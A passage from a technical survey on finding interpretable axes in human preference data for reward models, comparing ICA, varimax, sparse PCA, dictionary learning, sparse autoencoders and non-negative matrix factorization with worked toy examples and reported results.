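All four columns have a variance of 1, and the two columns in each pair are uncorrelated. But the first pair is not independent, because anyone with a large weight on "brevity plus warmth" must have a weight of 0 on "brevity against warmth".

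Kurtosis picks up the difference. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average fourth power, and excess kurtosis is that number minus 3, the Gaussian value. Let b and w be the tastes for brevity and warmth, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. An axis at an angle θ from brevity gives each person the weight y = b cos θ + w sin θ. Its variance is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 at every angle, so PCA cannot choose between the angles. Its excess kurtosis does change with the angle:

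cos⁴θ + 6 cos²θ sin²θ + sin⁴θ − 3 = −2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

The excess kurtosis is −2 at 0°, −1.25 at 30°, −1 at 45° and −2 again at 90°, which is the warmth axis. The directions furthest from Gaussian, at 0° and 90°, are therefore the true tastes. Their loadings on the response pairs are proportional to (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2), the two axes that SVD could not recover.

Independent component analysis looks for the least Gaussian axes because a wrongly rotated axis is a sum of independent variables, and by the central limit theorem such sums tend to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves. The widely used program FastICA often replaces kurtosis with a smoother measure, since kurtosis depends on an average of fourth powers, which a few extreme annotators can dominate.

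### When tastes are Gaussian

Comon also showed that if the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, the data determine them up to order, sign and scale. With two Gaussian tastes of equal variance, the density of annotators depends only on b² + w², an annotator's squared distance from the centre. Rotating the axes doesn't change that density, so every pair of perpendicular axes is independent. A single Gaussian taste can still be recovered, because the data determine the axes of the other tastes and only one direction is left for it.

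This could be a problem for preference data, because a taste that results from many small influences, such as upbringing, occupation and past experience with chatbots, will probably have a nearly normal distribution across people.

Noise makes the right rotation even harder to find, because the errors in annotators' estimated weights are roughly Gaussian. If the error has the same variance as the taste, the excess kurtosis in the example shrinks from −2 to −0.5 on the true axes and from −1 to −0.25 at 45°. Near the Gaussian value, the sampling error of kurtosis is about √(24/n) for n annotators. This is 0.13 for the 1,500 annotators in PRISM and 0.46 for the 115 in HH, where it is too large to tell the right rotation from the wrong one.

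Working with embedding differences has a similar drawback. If two responses vary independently, subtracting one from the other halves the excess kurtosis along every direction. Responses to the same prompt are not fully independent, so the actual reduction will differ, but subtraction generally makes the data more Gaussian, and ICA cannot separate Gaussian components.

### Simple structure and varimax

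Psychologists arrived at a close relative of ICA decades earlier. Louis Leon Thurstone, who studied mental tests, wanted each axis to represent a "scientifically meaningful category". In the 1930s and 1940s he proposed rotating the axes until the table of weights had as many zeros as possible, a pattern he called simple structure. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, reproduce his five rules. Roughly, they ask for:

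- at least one zero in every row
- a good number of zeros in every column
- for any two columns, several rows with a zero in one but not the other
- for any two columns, many rows with zeros in both, if there are four or more axes
- for any two columns, few rows without a zero in either

When these rules hold, a plot of any two columns shows most points near the origin or along two "radial streaks", one per axis. Thurstone rotated by hand and judged the plots by eye. In 1958 Henry Kaiser published varimax, which turned the idea into a formula that a computer can maximise. If U holds the principal components, with one row per annotator, varimax chooses the rotation R that maximises

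v(R) = Σ over axes ℓ of [ averageᵢ (UR)ᵢℓ⁴ − (averageᵢ (UR)ᵢℓ²)² ]

Each bracket is the variance of the squared weights on one axis. It is large when a few people have large weights and most have weights near zero.

Rohe and Zeng argue that the data can favour one rotation over another unless the factors are Gaussian. Many statisticians had objected that the data never can, because rotating the axes does not improve the fit. Whitening fixes the average square on each axis at 1, so the second term of the varimax formula is constant and varimax maximises the sum of the fourth powers. Varimax applied to whitened principal components is therefore a kind of ICA that selects only for high kurtosis.

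"Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference" proves that varimax rotation of principal components recovers the true factors, up to order and sign, if the factors are independent of each other, the rows are independent draws from one population, and every factor is leptokurtic, meaning that its kurtosis is above 3. The result also covers large, noisy tables that are mostly zeros. Any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, is leptokurtic. Thurstone's search for zeros was therefore an informal check for leptokurtosis, the condition that makes the rotation identifiable.

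The four annotators above fail this condition because each taste has a kurtosis of 1. On the true axes, every squared weight is 1, so the varimax score is 0. Rotating the axes by 45° makes each squared weight 0 or 2 and raises the score to 2. Varimax therefore returns "brevity plus warmth" and "brevity against warmth", which look like simple structure because every row has a zero. ICA recovers the true axes in this example because it can also use unusually low kurtosis.

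Now suppose that only one person in ten cares about brevity, half for it and half against, and that the same is true of warmth. Each taste then has a kurtosis of 10, and both methods find the true axes. With this symmetric pattern, varimax works as long as fewer than a third of people care about each quality, so it suits niche tastes, such as a liking for emoji, better than questions on which nearly everyone takes a side.

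Rohe and Zeng rotate the row and column factors of the matrix M separately, which gives M ≈ ZBYᵀ. Z holds the annotators' weights, Y the loadings of the response pairs, and B links the two sets of axes. An annotator-by-judgment matrix fits this model awkwardly because the model adds factors on the scale of the recorded entries. For zero-one choices, that means adding probabilities, whereas tastes add up in log-odds. Their theorem also treats a zero as an observation, but most empty cells in preference data are pairs the annotator never saw.

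### Whether tastes are independent

Politics, culture and education each shape many tastes, so it is doubtful that those tastes are independent across annotators. Among the annotators in *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of how people judge harmful requests to AI, political affiliation and the importance of religion correlated at −0.45, and conservatives tended to consider religion more important. If religious people prefer one kind of answer and conservatives another, the two preferences will tend to occur in the same people.

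Age may have a similar effect. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected comparisons of 28 language models from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. A model's rank shifted by an average of 2.8 places between age groups, 1.5 between political affiliations and 1.3 between ethnic groups. Any two qualities that appeal more to older people will be correlated across annotators of mixed ages.

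Correlated tastes cannot all survive whitening, which forces the axes to be uncorrelated. Suppose people either like or dislike caution (+1 or −1), likewise formality, and 75% of them have the same attitude to both. The correlation is 0.5. If ICA maximises the total squared excess kurtosis of its two axes, the first one is

1.12 × caution − 0.30 × formality

and the second is the same with the qualities swapped. Someone who likes both gets 0.82 on the first axis, while someone who likes caution and dislikes formality gets 1.41. An auditor who labelled this axis "caution" would conclude that the second person values caution much more, although they value it equally.

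ICA can also split a single taste across more than one axis. For example, people's taste for caution might depend entirely on their political leaning, and their taste for formality equally on political leaning and schooling. If leaning and schooling are independent, and at least one of them is non-Gaussian, ICA returns leaning and schooling as the axes. Formality has no axis of its own, so a developer who wanted more formal answers would have to raise the weights on both.

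Psychologists often handle correlated factors with oblique rotations, which don't keep the axes at right angles in the whitened space. *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2026) discusses a classic set of 24 mental tests with four correlated factors (spatial, verbal, speed and memory), which an orthogonal rotation might blur. Researchers still use varimax where its assumption of uncorrelated factors is doubtful. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) applied it to people's ratings of AI systems because it divided the questionnaire items more evenly between the two factors, while acknowledging that the data may not satisfy the assumption.

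Anonymous comparisons may not be enough to tell whether the assumption holds. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies a model in which the values people place on different alternatives follow a joint normal distribution. Pairwise choice probabilities are not enough to determine the correlations between those values, but best-of-three choice probabilities are.

ICA assumes independence across responses, rather than across people, when each row of the table is a response or a response pair, as in the embedding differences of Luo and colleagues. Two tastes may be unrelated across people even though the qualities occur together in text. For instance, longer answers usually contain more detail, but people who like length don't necessarily like detail. ICA on the annotators' weights could then separate the two, while ICA on the responses might merge them. The reverse can also happen.

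In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) measured this second kind of independence. They asked a language model for reasons to choose one option over another, condensed the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and found a direction in embedding space for each. The dimensions' independence scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.90 across moral dilemmas, films, wines and language-model responses, where higher is more independent. The named dimensions captured only about 6% of the variation between language-model responses, so most of the variation ICA would have to separate lay outside them.

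Researchers have more control over responses than over annotators, because they can write pairs in which length and warmth vary independently but cannot assign political views to annotators.

### Evidence from text embeddings

No published study appears to apply ICA to human preferences between language-model responses, or to the rewards learned from them. The closest use on human ratings may be Westad's *Independent component analysis and regression applied on sensory data*, which compares ICA with PCA on two sets of sensory ratings. In reward modelling, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that the reward-relevant factors can be identified as a block, but only up to an invertible transformation, so the rotation ambiguity within the block remains. The case for ICA on preference data therefore depends on how well it works on the embeddings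 that reward models use.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, give the clearest comparison of methods. They applied ICA to 300-dimensional word embeddings and found axes whose top words shared a clear theme. For example, "ferrari" had large values on both a car axis and an Italian axis. To measure readability, they took the top five words on each axis and added an intruder word. The score compares the intruder's distance from the top words with their distances from each other, so a higher score means a more coherent axis.

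| Method | Word intrusion score |
|---|---|
| ZCA (whitening that stays close to the original axes) | 1.04 |
| PCA | 1.13 |
| Varimax | 1.26 |
| ICA | 1.57 |

The measure is automatic, so it shows that the top words are close in meaning but not that people would agree on a label.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also fitted ICA separately to embeddings of seven languages, then matched the axes. Axes for first names, ships, countries, plants and meals appeared in every language. They also used matched axes to translate English words into five other languages. The top-ranked word was correct 19.5% of the time with ICA and 0.9% with PCA. A method trained on translation pairs reached 84.7%, so the ICA axes matched only partly across languages, but far better than principal components did.

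Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, moved from single words to text in context. They collected a million internal activations per layer from three small language models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They then drew 50 components at random from each model. Expert annotators read the top examples for each component, wrote a label, and tested it on new prompts, some that should activate the component and some that should not. They gave 127 of the 150 components a high-confidence label. A second expert tested those 127 labels with fresh prompts and found 121 supported and six partly supported.

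This is stronger evidence than labels based on top examples alone. However, the sample included only components on which the algorithm had converged, and the audit did not include PCA components or random directions for comparison. These axes are also far from reward axes. According to the labels, 98 of the 150 components mainly tracked a word, a short phrase or a surface feature such as capital letters. Caution and warmth are properties of whole responses, and Liu and Han found that components that depend on wider context tend to be less strongly non-Gaussian. The qualities that matter most to annotators may therefore be harder to isolate with ICA than a preference for particular words.

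They also found that classifiers using only the most relevant ICA components identified topics and other properties of text more accurately than classifiers using the same number of principal components. Deleting a few ICA components lowered the classifier score for the intended topic and had comparatively little effect on other topics. This modestly supports using ICA components for steering, but the test measured the effect on classifiers applied to the model's activations, not on the text the model writes.

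Other work suggests that readable axes are not guaranteed. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) applied ICA to text embeddings and found an axis of Finnish and translation vocabulary for an English–Finnish task, but no clear theme for some other datasets. It reports that the quality of such explanations depends heavily on the model and the data. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (Kitano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) found axes for objects, positions and colours in models that process images and text. In one model, the overall share of object and position axes was similar across five random starts, although individual components could change between fits.

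*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia et al., 2026) supports the idea that some rotations of an embedding space are more meaningful than others. It compared the built-in coordinates of 12 language models with random rotations, which preserve the geometry. The built-in coordinates matched other models, human brain responses and interpretable linguistic features better than the rotated ones did, though they fell well short of the best achievable match.

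ICA would be easy to try on Luo and colleagues' embedding differences, because they have already done the PCA that whitening requires. The remaining steps would be to rescale their top 50 components, rotate them and repeat the adaptation to new users. The accuracy might change, because their formula weights each head separately and so depends on the rotation. Rotation might also make the axes easier to name, but they would still be the same if every annotator had made the opposite choice, because kurtosis uses even powers.

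## Sparse axes and sparse autoencoders

Thurstone rotated axes after fitting them, until zeros appeared in the table. Sparse methods build the preference for zeros into the fit, which finds axes that reproduce the data well with few non-zero numbers. They assume that most qualities are irrelevant to most judgments. This is plausible for preference data, since two answers about visa rules may differ in length and caution but will rarely differ in humour. Sparse methods don't require axes to be at right angles, as PCA does, or tastes to be independent, as ICA does.

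### Counting non-zeros in the toy example

Brevity, (2, 0, 2), and warmth, (0, 2, 2), have four non-zero loadings in total, and so do brevity and "brevity minus warmth", (2, −2, 0). We therefore can't tell which pair of axes is right by counting loadings alone, but we can if we also count the annotators' non-zero weights.

| Axes | Non-zero loadings | Non-zero weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity; warmth | 4 | 4 | 8 |
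| Brevity; brevity minus warmth | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Brevity plus warmth; brevity against warmth (SVD) | 5 | 5 | 10 |

On the true axes, A and B each need one axis and C needs two. If "brevity minus warmth" replaces warmth, B needs two as well, because B's row is now brevity minus the second axis. The lowest possible total with two axes is eight, and only brevity and warmth reach it.

The result depends on who is in the table, and sparsity tends to merge two tastes when most people hold both. The earlier crowd has 95 people like C, who value both qualities, and five like A, who value only brevity. With brevity and warmth as the axes, the crowd needs 195 non-zero weights, because everyone like C uses both. If the second axis is instead C's whole row, (2, 2, 4), each person needs only one axis, for a total of 100 weights. The sparsest description therefore sorts people into two types and has no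 axis for warmth.

### Sparse loadings and sparse activations

Sparsity can mean that each axis affects few judgments (sparse loadings) or that each judgment depends on few axes (sparse activations). Suppose accuracy affects the judgments of all 100 response pairs in a dataset, and nine narrower qualities, such as emoji use, affect ten judgments each. The average judgment depends on only 1.9 of the ten axes, so the activations are sparse. But the accuracy axis affects every judgment, so a method that requires sparse loadings would tend to split it up or drop part of it.

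In a table of embedding differences, sparse activations still mean that a pair of responses differs in only a few ways, but sparse loadings mean that an axis uses only a few embedding dimensions. Sparse loadings make an axis easier to read only if the individual dimensions mean something, and the dimensions have no labels.

### Sparse PCA

Sparse PCA produces sparse loadings. Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2006), in *Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, start from the complaint that an ordinary principal component typically gives every variable a non-zero loading, which makes it hard to interpret. They rewrite PCA as a regression problem and add a penalty:

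minimise Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − ABᵀxᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖βⱼ‖² + Σⱼ λ₁ⱼ ‖βⱼ‖₁, with AᵀA = I

Here xᵢ is a row of the table. Bᵀ compresses it to one number per axis, and A rebuilds the row from those numbers. The columns βⱼ of B are the loadings. The first two terms alone return ordinary principal components. The last term adds up the absolute values of the loadings, which makes some loadings zero.

For very wide tables, Zou and colleagues recommend a version that alternates between updating A and updating B. To update B, the program multiplies the current axis by XᵀX, where X is the whole table, then moves every entry towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. In the toy example, multiplying the first SVD axis by XᵀX gives (14.7, 14.7, 29.4). Moving each entry towards zero by 15 leaves (0, 0, 14.4), so only pair 3 has a nonzero entry.

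That axis is very sparse, but it isn't brevity or warmth. The algorithm starts from the ordinary components, which treat pairs 1 and 2 symmetrically. Each step preserves that symmetry, so the algorithm never reaches (2, 0, 2), however strong the penalty is.

Sparse PCA does better on tables whose columns have names. One dataset holds 13 measurements, such as length and moisture, of 180 pit props, the timbers that hold up mine tunnels. The first six ordinary principal components have 78 non-zero loadings and explain 86.9% of the variation. With sparse PCA, Zou and colleagues reduced the non-zero loadings to 18 and explained 75.8%. Three of their six axes use only one measurement each, so they need no interpretation.

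A common shortcut is to run ordinary PCA and ignore the small loadings. An auditor who reads only the top of a list does the same thing. Zou and colleagues show that this can mix separate factors. They built ten variables from three hidden factors, the third largely a copy of the second. On the first component, the four variables that measured the second factor had loadings of 0.395, and the two that measured the third had loadings of 0.401. Keeping the top four loadings therefore selected two variables from each of these factors, whereas sparse PCA selected exactly the four for the second factor.

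Sparse loadings also have a statistical justification. *Theoretical Guarantees for Sparse Principal Component Analysis based on the Elastic Net* (2022) points out that ordinary PCA does not reliably converge on the true directions when the number of variables is comparable to or larger than the number of observations. An annotator-by-judgment matrix usually has more response pairs (variables) than people (observations).

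### Dictionary learning

Dictionary learning puts the penalty on the activations instead. In the formulation of Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, the task is to

minimise Σᵢ ( ½‖xᵢ − Dαᵢ‖² + λ‖αᵢ‖₁ ), with every column of D at most one unit long

The columns of D are the axes, and together they form the dictionary. The vector αᵢ holds the activations of row i. Without the limit on the axes' length, the program could make the penalty tiny by scaling the axes up and the activations down, without setting any activations to zero.

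The penalty uses the sum of absolute values because it is much easier to minimise than the number of non-zeros. In the toy example, with annotators as rows and axes of length one, the sum is 11.3 for the true axes (brevity and warmth), 12.6 for the SVD axes, and 17.0 for brevity paired with "brevity minus warmth". The true axes also have the fewest non-zeros.

Fitting alternates between finding the best activations for each row with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the activations fixed. Mairal and colleagues prove that their version settles at a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, though a better dictionary may exist elsewhere. The dictionary can also hold more axes than the data have dimensions. Their example uses 200 axes for image patches of 100 numbers, with each patch using about ten axes.

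Mairal and colleagues obtain sparse PCA in the same framework by adding a limit on the absolute values inside each column of D, which makes the loadings sparse as well.

Sparse activations can make the axes identifiable, but the guarantees are demanding. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) proves that, for a dictionary of m axes of which each input uses at most k, a suitable set of

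N = m(k − 1) × (m choose k) + m

inputs determines the dictionary up to order and scale, with an error proportional to the noise. For 32 axes with four in use, N is about 3.5 million, roughly 15 times the number of comparisons in Community Alignment. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the theorem gives a sufficient number and not a minimum. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) adds that most of the theory does not directly address dictionaries with fewer axes than dimensions, the usual case for preference data.

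### The sparse autoencoder

Dictionary learning has to solve a small optimisation problem for every new input. A sparse autoencoder trains a network to produce the activations in one step. In the standard form, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, set out, an input z passes through an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(Wₑz + bₑ) and ẑ = W_d f + b_d

Training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

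ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector f holds the activations, and the columns of W_d are the dictionary. As in dictionary learning, the first term of the objective encourages accurate reconstruction and the second encourages few active features. Many recent autoencoders drop the second term and keep only the K largest activations.

Most of the recent interest in sparse autoencoders comes from research into the inner workings of language models, where a dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that they fully recover the true features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where an input almost never contains more than one feature. This guarantee doesn't apply when inputs contain several features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that autoencoders that perform alike can learn different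 features.

### From response pairs to named features

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough application of sparse axes to preference data. It analyses seven datasets, including LM Arena, Community Alignment, HH, PRISM and Reddit comments ranked by votes. It excludes questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because an embedding is unlikely to show whether an answer is right.

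The method turns each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracts one embedding in each pair from the other, in random order. For each dataset, it trains a separate autoencoder on these differences, with 32 features, of which an average of four are active per pair. The limit on active features applies to batches of pairs, so a pair that differs in many ways can use more than four.

Movva and colleagues adapted the sparse autoencoder to preference data in two ways. They used a much smaller dictionary than usual, because they found that a few features are enough to describe how responses differ. They also removed the ReLU so that activations can be negative. A positive activation means the first response shows more of the feature, and a negative one means the second does. With the ReLU, the autoencoder wasted capacity by learning the same feature twice, once for each response.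 Following earlier work, they trained the network to reconstruct the data from the first eight features alone as well as from all 32, which encourages a mix of broad and narrow features.

A language model then writes five descriptions of each feature. For each description, it reads a different set of five pairs on which the feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the responses. To test each description, a second language model reads 300 new pairs on which the feature is active and decides which response, if either, fits the description better. Fidelity is the correlation between these verdicts and the activations. Movva and colleagues keep the description with the highest fidelity and discard the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

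This test is an easier version of the naming test in which a label has to predict scores on unseen responses. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for only 3% of the variation in the activations. Taking the best of five descriptions makes passing even easier. Movva and colleagues say a short description will rarely capture a feature fully, and advise users to read pairs across the whole range of activations.

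The same naming procedure was also run on 32 principal components and on the 32 embedding dimensions with the highest variance. The table shows averages over the seven datasets.

| Axes | Mean fidelity | Passed the test (of 32) | Passed and not redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Single embedding dimensions | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

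This is direct evidence that sparse axes are easier to name than orthogonal ones on preference data. Part of the gap may come from the test, which uses only pairs where the axis is non-zero. A sparse feature is non-zero on about one pair in eight, while a principal component is non-zero on nearly all pairs, including many where it hardly matters. This difference can't explain why single dimensions did better than principal components, since both are non-zero on nearly all pairs. An axis made of one embedding dimension has the sparsest loadings possible, so the result suggests that the built-in coordinates carry some meaning, as de Varda and colleagues found inside language models. The comparison does not include ICA or varimax, which might have narrowed the gap.

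The number of features is a judgment call. When Movva and colleagues increased it from 32 to 128, the share of features that were both well described and distinct fell from 39.3% to 29.2%, and predictions of people's choices did not improve. But the number of distinct features on Community Alignment still rose from 24 to 72. An auditor looking for rare problems might accept the repetition, while a developer who wants a handful of controls probably would not.

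Some overlap remains even with 32 features. On LM Arena, separate features cover refusals in general, one-sentence refusals, and explicit content produced instead of a refusal. Anyone who wanted to change how the reward treats refusals would have to find and adjust all of them.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

The order of the responses is random, so the features do not depend on which response people chose. The same was true of Luo and colleagues' PCA components, which was a weakness because they presented the components as preferences. Movva and colleagues make finding such features an explicit first stage. They call these features a dataset's **measurable preferences**, meaning the ways its responses differ and so what it could reveal a preference about. They call the features that also predict people's choices **expressed preferences**.

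The first stage shows which preferences a dataset could measure before anyone pays for annotation. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, people were asked to start conversations about values, but the preferences that the two datasets can measure differ. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and its features mostly concern style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's responses came from one model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and its features concern content, such as tradition, technology or the environment.

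To find expressed preferences, Movva and colleagues fit a regression for each feature:

P(first response preferred) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

Here zⱼ is the activation of feature j and ℓ is the difference in word count. The coefficient βⱼ therefore measures how feature j relates to preference when responses are equally long. Without this control, any feature common in long answers would look popular, because people often favour longer answers. The control can also remove too much, because if people like an answer for its extra detail, the added words are part of what they like.

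The results are also reported as a change in win rate, which is the average change in a response's predicted chance of winning when it has the feature and the other response does not.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LM Arena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| LM Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| HH | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
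| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of lists | −48% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |

HH and LM Arena contain opposite preferences about refusing harmful requests. Developers often mix such datasets to train one model, and an ordinary reward model would learn from both sets of preferences without showing the conflict.

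The sustainability feature shows that a correlation with choices does not by itself establish a preference. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. One person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and got an answer about renting clothes to protect the environment. Annotators probably rejected such answers because they were irrelevant. Indifference to the environment seems less likely, since 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including in questions where it matters.

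Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that any feature causes people's choices. To test this, researchers would have to change one feature of a response, leave the rest alone, and ask people to choose again. Language models can now write such edits fairly well. *RewardExplainer* (2026) explains reward models by adding features to responses or removing them, and two language models rated the quality of its rewrites above 9 out of 10 on average. These scores don't guarantee that nothing else changed, but this kind of test gives much stronger evidence of causation than a regression does.

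### How much of people's choices the features capture

Movva and colleagues tested how well all 32 features together predict choices. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random pair in which the first response won than to a random pair in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5. They compared the features with the full embeddings and with a reward model fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter language model.

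| Dataset | Reward model | Full embeddings | 32 sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 |
| HH | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 |

The sparse features average 0.672, against 0.766 for the reward model. Two-thirds of that gap is between the reward model and the full embeddings, so no linear decomposition of these embeddings could close that part. Reducing the embeddings from 1,536 dimensions to 32 features lowers the average by only 0.031. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, found that five to ten concepts carried much of the signal in the embeddings.

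Datasets vary widely around this average. On LM Arena, the features reproduce 93% of the reward model's advantage over guessing, so a list of them describes fairly completely what the reward model has learned to predict. On HH they reproduce 30%, so an auditor reading such a list would miss most of what drives the predictions. Part of the problem on HH is that the embeddings cover only the response. Adding terms for how the response relates to the prompt raised their AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

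Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred a response, which provides another check on the features. For 5,000 choices, a language model compared the explanation with the four most active features and found at least one match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The features therefore capture things that annotators notice, but the high rate for inactive features means that many matches are loose. The judge also ignored direction, so an explanation praising a discussion of AI would match a feature described as not discussing AI. The test can show that a feature's subject was relevant, but not whether the annotator liked it.

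Finally, three machine learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 features that predicted choices. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. But they rated interpretability by whether the description was clear, so a clear but wrong description would have passed. Fidelity is better evidence of whether a description fits its feature.

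An alternative to decomposition is to ask a language model to read the pairs and propose principles, as Inverse Constitutional AI does. Movva and colleagues compared ten features from each method on each of five datasets. After controlling for length and for the method's other features, 43 of the 50 features from their own method predicted choices, against 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The Inverse Constitutional AI principles were broader, and on LM Arena none of them captured the preference for unsafe answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues also start with names and then look for the matching directions. This guarantees readable names but finds only qualities that a language model proposes, while an autoencoder can find a pattern that nobody suspected.

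### Correcting labels and adjusting one taste

The refusal feature in the LM Arena data was most active on pairs in which one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Its scores for other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

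Changing a small set of examples had a large and specific effect, which is good evidence that the axis identifies a real cause of the reward model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the axis can be used for steering, because the researchers changed the training data rather than the weight of an axis, and tested which answers the reward model preferred rather than what a language model would write. A developer who already knew about the problem could have looked for refusals with a keyword search, but the autoencoder let the researchers find the problem without having to guess at it first.

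The same swap changed the ranking of chatbots on LM Arena. The ratings of 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. Some of the apparent difference in quality came from models' tendency to refuse.

The other experiment adjusted a weight for each person. Movva and colleagues let the weight of each feature vary between annotators in Community Alignment, and the weight for paragraphs instead of lists varied by far the most. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The researchers fitted a common model to annotators who had made few judgments. For each of the others, they then adjusted only this weight, using one to 16 of that person's conversations. With 16, AUC on the person's remaining conversations rose by up to 1.1%. When few conversations were available, choosing those in which the responses differed most in format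 gave larger gains than choosing at random.

The gain is small, and methods that adapt the whole reward model may achieve more. But named axes let a developer choose which preferences a chatbot adapts to. For example, the developer can let it learn that a user likes paragraphs but not learn the user's politics, since adapting to those could trap the user in an echo chamber. The developer could not separate these preferences with axes that mix several qualities.

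### SparseRM and the model's own activations

Movva and colleagues study a dataset through a general-purpose text embedding. Other researchers apply sparse autoencoders to a language model's internal activations and build a reward model from the resulting features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses features that a language model has described. SparseRM, by Liu and colleagues, uses existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

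SparseRM starts with pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Liu and colleagues compare how often each feature is active in the two groups, then select the 128 features most skewed towards preferred responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. They project a new response's representation onto the 256 corresponding dictionary directions, and a small neural network converts the projections into a reward. The method uses people's choices to select these directions, whereas the principal components of uncentred differences are computed without them.

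With Gemma 2 9B, the selected directions predicted choices correctly 94.4% of the time on a safety dataset, 90.2% on adversarial requests and 93.6% on truthfulness. Random directions reached 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%. As with Luo and colleagues' heads, most of the accuracy comes from having many directions and some labelled examples, and selecting the directions adds at most a few points. A network trained on the full activations did as well or slightly better, at 94.7%, 90.3% and 93.6%.

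Liu and colleagues argue that sparse directions generalize better to new text than full activations do. When they used each reward model to filter a language model's training data, the language model's final scores were 0.3 to 1.2 points higher with SparseRM than with the full activations on all three datasets. The safety test had about 1,000 examples, so differences of that size could be due to chance.

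SparseRM is also less readable than its name suggests. The autoencoder's activations are sparse, but SparseRM computes the reward from a response's components along 256 directions, and almost all of these components are nonzero. Liu and colleagues used the components because the sparse activations predicted less well, at 92.4%, 88.4% and 91.4%. The neural network then mixes all 256 numbers, so an auditor can't find a single weight for how much each direction counts.

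## Non-negative axes and the problem of dislikes

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) requires every annotator weight and every loading to be zero or more, so an axis can add to a response's appeal but never subtract from it. NMF often produces zeros without the penalty that sparse methods need, because positive numbers can't cancel each other out. It recovers brevity and warmth from the toy example, which SVD could not do, but it doesn't apply directly when one annotator dislikes something that another likes.

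### Factoring without subtraction

NMF looks for the W and H that

minimise ‖M − WH‖², with every entry of W and H at least 0

The double bars stand for the sum of squared errors over all cells. Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, fit the two factors by applying these rules in turn:

Hₖⱼ ← Hₖⱼ × (WᵀM)ₖⱼ / (WᵀWH)ₖⱼ

Wᵢₖ ← Wᵢₖ × (MHᵀ)ᵢₖ / (WHHᵀ)ᵢₖ

Each rule multiplies an entry by a ratio of non-negative numbers, so no entry can become negative. If WH already equals M, every ratio is 1 and nothing changes.

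Suppose we know the weights of annotators A, B and C and want the loadings, and we start every loading at 1. The first update turns the brevity axis from (1, 1, 1) into (1.33, 0.67, 2), and the second turns it into (1.6, 0.5, 2). Later updates keep moving it towards the true axis, (2, 0, 2), but the middle entry takes about 100 updates to fall to around 0.01. Each update multiplies the current entry, so an entry that starts at exactly zero stays there. The starting values therefore have to be positive.

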